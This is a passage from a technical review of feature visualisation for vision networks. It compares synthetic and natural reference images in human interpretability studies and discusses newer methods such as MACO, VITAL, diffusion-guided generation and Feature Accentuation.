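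These worst-case results concern the image for which the viewer's prediction is worst, rather than the average photograph, and they require the prediction to work for every possible unit of a given type. They are therefore compatible with the 82% that participants scored with synthetic references in 2020. A person's way of reading these images can be right for most of the units that training produces, even though it would be wrong for other units with the same visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn, but they leave open how often this happens, because answering that would require a much better theory of what training produces.

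The two-choice task is also easier than the task in the theorems because its query images are extreme. The theorems are more relevant to the experiments with less extreme queries, in which accuracy with synthetic references fell almost to chance. They show that no method of interpreting the extremes could have ruled out this fall for every unit, though they do not predict it.

The theorems do not explain why photographs help more. Geirhos and colleagues say that they could extend the theorems to natural exemplars, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still behave very differently nearby. Photographs that produce extreme activations therefore guarantee no more than synthetic images do. If photographs are better in practice, the reason must lie in the units that networks actually learn, the photographs people need to judge, or the people themselves.

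The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and the researchers tested this with human scores for 84 InceptionV1 units. They started feature visualisation from each of a unit's 20 most activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. A linear unit's gradient would not change direction at all. Units whose gradients changed direction less in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001).

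The correlation weakened when Geirhos and colleagues included all 512 steps. A different measure, which compared the whole path with a straight line, showed no relationship (0.02, p = 0.86). The result depends on the measure and the number of steps, so it is only a hint that simpler units are easier to understand. They call it very preliminary evidence.

### Familiarity with photographs

People are much more familiar with photographs than with synthetic images of CNN units. Zimmermann and colleagues suggested in 2021 that this could explain why participants who saw natural references agreed more with one another. Familiarity might also explain why, in the laboratory, people answered faster and more confidently with photographs, and why a few found synthetic images exhausting. But all of this could equally happen if synthetic images contained less useful information, since people are also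 slow and unsure when an image is uninformative.

The results for experts in Experiment II make it unlikely that a little experience removes the disadvantage of synthetic images. Familiarity could still have an effect, because even experts have seen far fewer synthetic images than photographs.

In the occlusion task, natural and synthetic images were equally helpful to people working out which part of a bird mattered. Natural images should have helped more if people find photographs easier to read, or if synthetic images show the wrong features. The result is limited evidence against these explanations, however, because references of any kind helped so little in that task.

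Familiarity may still be needed to explain the advantage of natural images, even though the program that computes the MIS has no life experience and also does worse with synthetic references. DreamSim, the similarity measure behind the MIS, was adjusted using human judgements and may have picked up people's difficulties with unfamiliar images from them.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

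The most informative experiment would test both natural and synthetic references with both natural and synthetic queries. If people match pictures, they should do well whenever the references and queries are of the same kind, including when both are synthetic. If people have trouble interpreting synthetic images, they should do worst when both are synthetic.

These four combinations would not distinguish picture matching from a difference in route, because synthetic references should also predict synthetic queries well if both activate the unit in the same unusual way. The experiment would also need synthetic references that the network processes more like photographs, as measured by R. These should look as similar to the query photographs as the ordinary synthetic images do, as measured by DreamSim. Better predictions with these references would suggest that the route matters.

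| References | Queries | If people match pictures | If synthetic images use another route | If people read photographs better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | High | High | Highest |
| Synthetic | Natural | Low | Low | Lower |
| Natural | Synthetic | Low | Low | Lower |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | High | High | Lowest |
| Synthetic, with a higher R but equal similarity | Natural | Still low | Higher | Still lower |

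The explanations may all contribute, in which case the results would fall between these patterns and the sizes of the differences would matter more than the order. The synthetic queries would also need to come from separate optimisation runs, preferably using a different visualisation method. Otherwise they might be near-copies of the references, and participants could match them without understanding the unit.

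## Newer visualisation methods and newer human tests

Researchers have developed several new visualisation methods since 2017, partly because the older images are hard to read in large networks. The newer images are easier to recognise, and in one study they clearly helped people more than images made with the 2017 method. But most of the human tests compared synthetic images only with other synthetic images, so they can't show whether the new images help more than photographs. One 2024 study did include photographs, and the synthetic image did slightly better, but the task was designed around cases where the photograph was likely to mislead.

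### Fixing the strength of each wave

The 2017 method treats an image as a sum of wave patterns and makes it easier for the ascent to change the broad waves than the fine ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues introduced a method called MACO. They found that favouring the broad waves, as the 2017 method does, was not enough for newer networks. In the images that the 2017 method produced for a vision transformer, the fine waves had far more energy than they do in photographs.

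Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which sets where its light and dark bands fall. Together they form one number:

z = r · e^(iφ)

MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the ascent change only the phases. The ascent can therefore slide the existing waves until they combine into shapes, but it can't add extra fine ripples. For example, a broad wave and a weaker one three times as fine can add up to a wide band with steep sides. Sliding the fine wave by half a cycle turns the band into a narrow ridge. Fel and colleagues optimised the phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase, not magnitude.

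MACO needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise. It can also apply a transparency mask, which hides the parts of the image that mattered least during gradient ascent. It uses no learned model of photographs, which could add its own shapes to the image.

In September 2023, Fel and colleagues tested MACO with a version of the occlusion task. In this task, people see two partly covered copies of a photograph and predict which one activates a unit more. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, leaving 174. One group saw images made with the 2017 method, one saw MACO images with the mask, one saw MACO images without it, and a control group saw no reference images. No group saw natural exemplars.

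The units were output units for 19 classes, such as broccoli, llama and cowboy boot, in two CNNs (VGG16 and ResNet50) and a vision transformer. Each participant completed 57 trials, one for each class in each network. In their pilot study, patches on the background had made many answers obvious, so the researchers moved them onto another object or a different part of the same object.

They reported the results as differences in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The last column below converts these into odds, and the bottom row can be calculated from the other rows.

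| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask against the 2017 method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with mask against the 2017 method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| The 2017 method against no images | 0.26 | 1.3 |

For example, if people without images were right 60% of the time, these figures would correspond to an accuracy of about 66% with the 2017 method, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. Every comparison was significant except the one in the bottom row. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that the mask helped.

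MACO images were therefore more useful than the older ones for these units. Fel and colleagues also concluded that MACO helps people understand deeper networks, whereas the 2017 method does not. The evidence for this is weaker, because their final analysis assumed that each method had the same effect in all three networks. An analysis that let the effects differ fitted the data almost as well, so it is unclear whether MACO's advantage depends on the network.

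An output unit also has a name, which makes it much easier to explain than a unit in the middle of a network. A participant who recognises broccoli in a MACO image can choose the copy in which the broccoli is still visible. The word "broccoli" or a photograph of broccoli would probably have worked as well. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 thesis that also describes the study, Fel suggests a similar experiment on meaningful directions in a network's activation space. These directions have no ready-made names, so this would be a harder test of MACO, but it would still need a group shown photographs to determine whether MACO images or photographs help more.

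### Copying the internal features of photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer tried a different approach in *VITAL*. Instead of making the activation as high as possible, their method makes a synthetic image produce the same mix of internal features as real images do. For a unit in the middle of a network, it works as follows:

1. Cut the training photographs into patches and keep the 50 that activate the unit most, each from a different photograph.
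2. Run the patches through the network and record the values in the feature maps of several earlier layers.
3. Sort the values in each map from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists over the 50 patches.
4. Change the synthetic image until its own sorted values are close to these averages.

Suppose a map that responds to eyes has four positions, and its sorted values in the patches average 0, 0, 1 and 8. A synthetic image covered in eyes might give 8, 8, 8 and 8, with a mean squared difference of about 44. An image with one eye might give 0, 0, 0 and 8, with a difference of 0.25. The method therefore discourages the repetition common in older images, but it lets the eye appear anywhere in the image because it sorts the values.

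Matching features this way would also copy irrelevant ones, such as the grass around a bird when the unit responds to beaks. The researchers reduce this by multiplying each value by its estimated contribution to the unit's activation. They estimate this contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an activation back through the network.

The original argument for synthetic images was that optimisation could reveal what causes a unit to activate without relying on a set of photographs. VITAL loses much of that independence because it builds its images from natural exemplars. If the top 50 patches never show wire mesh, the synthetic image probably won't either. Whether it leaves out the grass depends on how accurate the relevance estimates are. A VITAL image is closer to a summary of the exemplars than to a second source of evidence, so the obvious test is whether it helps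 people more than the exemplars do.

In the part of the 58-volunteer study about inner units, participants saw natural image crops that strongly activated a unit and rated how well synthetic images matched them. Across ten units, they gave VITAL images roughly ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 as MACO images. VITAL had an advantage because it optimises its images to share the features of such crops. The study used natural images as the standard for judging synthetic ones, so it did not compare how well the two help people predict what activates a unit.

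The other two parts used output units. In one, participants rated how well an image fitted a class name. In the other, they described an image in their own words without knowing the class, and a language model measured how close each description was to the right answer. The median similarity was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods. The descriptions are better evidence than the ratings because participants could not rely on a given name, but they test whether people can recognise a class rather than predict an activation.

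The researchers also ran an occlusion test with 42 people on four output units and nine inner units from ResNet50. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

| Method | Output units, correct | Inner units, correct | Inner units, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% | 2.43 |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% | 2.14 |
| The 2017 method | 90.5% | 87.3% | 2.05 |

These percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the output units and 126 for the inner units. If so, participants answered correctly on inner units 120 times with VITAL and 112 times with MACO. That difference is about 1.9 standard errors if every answer were independent, so VITAL's lead is suggestive at best.

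It is also unclear how much any of the images helped, because the researchers report no scores for people who saw photographs instead, or no reference images. Participants scored 87% on inner units even with the 2017 method, compared with 67% in the original occlusion study. These trials must have been much easier, and the patches may have given away many of the answers, as they did in the MACO pilot.

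The older methods may have been at a disadvantage too. For 90 inner units, the researchers compared the activations from synthetic images with those from each unit's 50 best photographs. VITAL images produced higher activations than the photographs in about 56% of comparisons, versus 31% for the 2017 method and 26% for MACO. Tuning the older methods' images for each unit, as in the nine-network study, might have narrowed VITAL's lead.

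### Using a model of what photographs look like

Other recent methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into a realistic image in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes a diffusion model generate images that strongly activate a chosen unit. The images can only show what a prompt can convey, which is a drawback for units that respond to a texture with no name.

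Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, steer the generator without words. At each step, their method nudges the picture towards a higher activation. The aim is to produce images with a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(β·A(x))

where p(x) is how probable image x is as a natural image, A(x) is its activation and β sets how much the activation counts. Suppose a photograph of a gull gives an activation of 8 and a strange collage of feathers gives 10, but the photograph is 1,000 times as probable. With β = 1, the method would still favour the photograph by about 135 to 1. With β = 4, it would favour the collage by about 3 to 1. Activation maximisation corresponds to a very large β, where only the highest activation matters.

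The researchers compared this method with MACO and a prompt-based method on 100 features of the network DINOv3. Four people and two AI models saw sets of four generated images, without knowing which method had made them, and scored how clear the common theme was from 1 to 4. The people's average score was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for the prompt-based method. The article shows natural exemplars beside some of the generated images, but the raters did not score the natural exemplars.

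A generator trained to make realistic pictures would probably produce images with clear themes, whether or not those themes are faithful to the network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking content and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

### A direct comparison with a natural exemplar

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method that starts from a photograph instead of noise and exaggerates whatever activates the unit. It maximises

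A(x) − λ · ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where x₀ is the original photograph, h(x) is the network's activity for image x in an early layer and λ sets how strongly the result must resemble the original. With a suitable λ, a photograph of a feather boa might keep its composition but gain bolder feathers. If λ is too low, new content spreads across the whole picture, and if it is too high, nothing visible changes.

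The researchers designed their human test around photographs that activate a unit strongly but differ from its usual exemplars. They chose 50 random units from mixed4e in InceptionV1 and used the activation at a single position instead of the mean. The natural exemplar for each unit was the image crop with the highest activation. The target that participants needed to understand was a second crop, chosen from the 1,000 highest activations because the network represented it most differently from the exemplar.

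For a feather unit, the exemplar might be an owl and the target a feather boa. Both query images would be crops that the network represents as similar to the boa, but one would activate the unit strongly and the other not at all. One group got the exaggerated boa as an explanation, another got the owl, and a third got no explanation.

| Explanation | Participants | Correct | Units for which it was best |
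|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated target | 98 | 58.4% | 22 |
| Natural exemplar | 97 | 55.9% | 14 |
| None | 98 | 50.3% | 17 |

The researchers report that the exaggerated images improved predictions by an average of 2.5 percentage points (p = 0.021). They also give standard errors of about 5 points, which would be too large for that gap to be statistically significant. A 5-point standard error is what a score based on only 98 answers would have. If every participant judged all 50 units, each group gave about 4,900 answers and the standard error was probably closer to 1 point, which fits the p-value better.

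Even so, the result is a narrow exception to the earlier findings. The researchers put the natural exemplar at a disadvantage by choosing a target as unlike it as possible, while making the synthetic image from the target itself. A photograph similar to the target, or the usual set of nine exemplars, would be a stronger comparison. The exaggerated images were also the best explanation for fewer than half of the units, so the small gap might not hold for another 50 units. Scores were close to 50%, so neither kind of image explained these unusual cases well.

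The method addresses the finding by Geirhos and colleagues that ordinary synthetic images activate a network differently from photographs. Using a similar measure, the method's developers compared the network's internal activity for images of the same class. The activity was more similar between exaggerated images and photographs than between different photographs. This is partly because the method starts with a photograph and penalises changes in an early layer. Exaggerated images also look much more like photographs than ordinary visualisations do, so the experiment can't show whether the similarity in activity or in appearance helped people.

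### Locating and describing features

Recent human tests have moved away from comparing kinds of reference image. In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), 48 people saw six images that strongly excited an InceptionV1 unit, then tried to pick out another exciting image and one that strongly inhibited the unit. They found the exciting image easily in every layer tested, but were much worse at finding the inhibiting one in the middle and late layers than in the first. This is further evidence for showing weakly activating images as well.

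Other researchers test descriptions in words. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compares five methods that automatically describe what a vision unit responds to. Its researchers cut the estimated cost of a large human study from $108,000 to $720. The same approach could make it cheaper to test reference images on many units.

Colin and colleagues ran the largest recent study, which covered six vision transformers and used about 13,400 answers from 377 people. Their control experiment showed that people can partly solve the two-choice task by elimination, so they replaced it with two other tasks. In one, participants click where they think a feature is active in a new photograph. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence and rate their confidence.

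The features were units of sparse autoencoders, not the networks' own units. For each feature, participants saw one MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Everyone saw all three together, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

The researchers scored each click by comparing the heat at the chosen point with the rest of the photograph's heatmap. If p is the share of the heatmap at or below the clicked value, and m is the share at or below the average value, the score is

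s = 0.5 · p/m, when p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

For example, if 70% of the heatmap is at or below the average, a click at the 94th percentile scores 0.9 and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25. Purely random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.4, which is lower than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues treat as chance. A score of 0.5 corresponds to clicking on a point of average heat. People also don't click at random, and they may do well just by choosing the most conspicuous object, so a group shown no explanations would give a better baseline.

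The table gives the median click score as a percentage, the agreement between different people's descriptions, and their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Network | What it learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
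| DINOv3 | Unlabelled images | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest click score and the least agreement. This fits the earlier evidence that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether predictions are correct.

Click scores were higher for networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas (rank correlation 0.91). In the nine-network study, though, the local contrast of a unit's feature map hardly predicted its score. The two results are compatible, because having a clear location directly improves a feature's score in a click test. The new correlation also compares only six networks, not individual features.

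These scores describe components extracted from the final layers of transformers, so they do not carry over to CNN units. The tasks would still work for CNN units, whose feature maps already show where they are active. Separate groups could see only the photographs, only the synthetic images, both or neither, and then click on a new photograph. This would test whether people can find the relevant part of an image without relying on large patches or elimination.

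Colin and colleagues used pilot judgements of 80 units to simulate smaller studies by dropping some of the data. The average score typically varied by 0.006 when they kept 60 of the units, but by 0.028 when they kept all 80 with just three answers about one image for each. The 0.006 figure is too low for a whole network, because any 60 of the same 80 units overlap heavily. For 60 units drawn from thousands, the variation would be about 0.013, still less than half of 0.028. This suggests that, on a limited budget, a study of whether synthetic or natural images help more on average should test many units with a few answers each, whereas a study of which units benefit from synthetic images would need many answers per unit.
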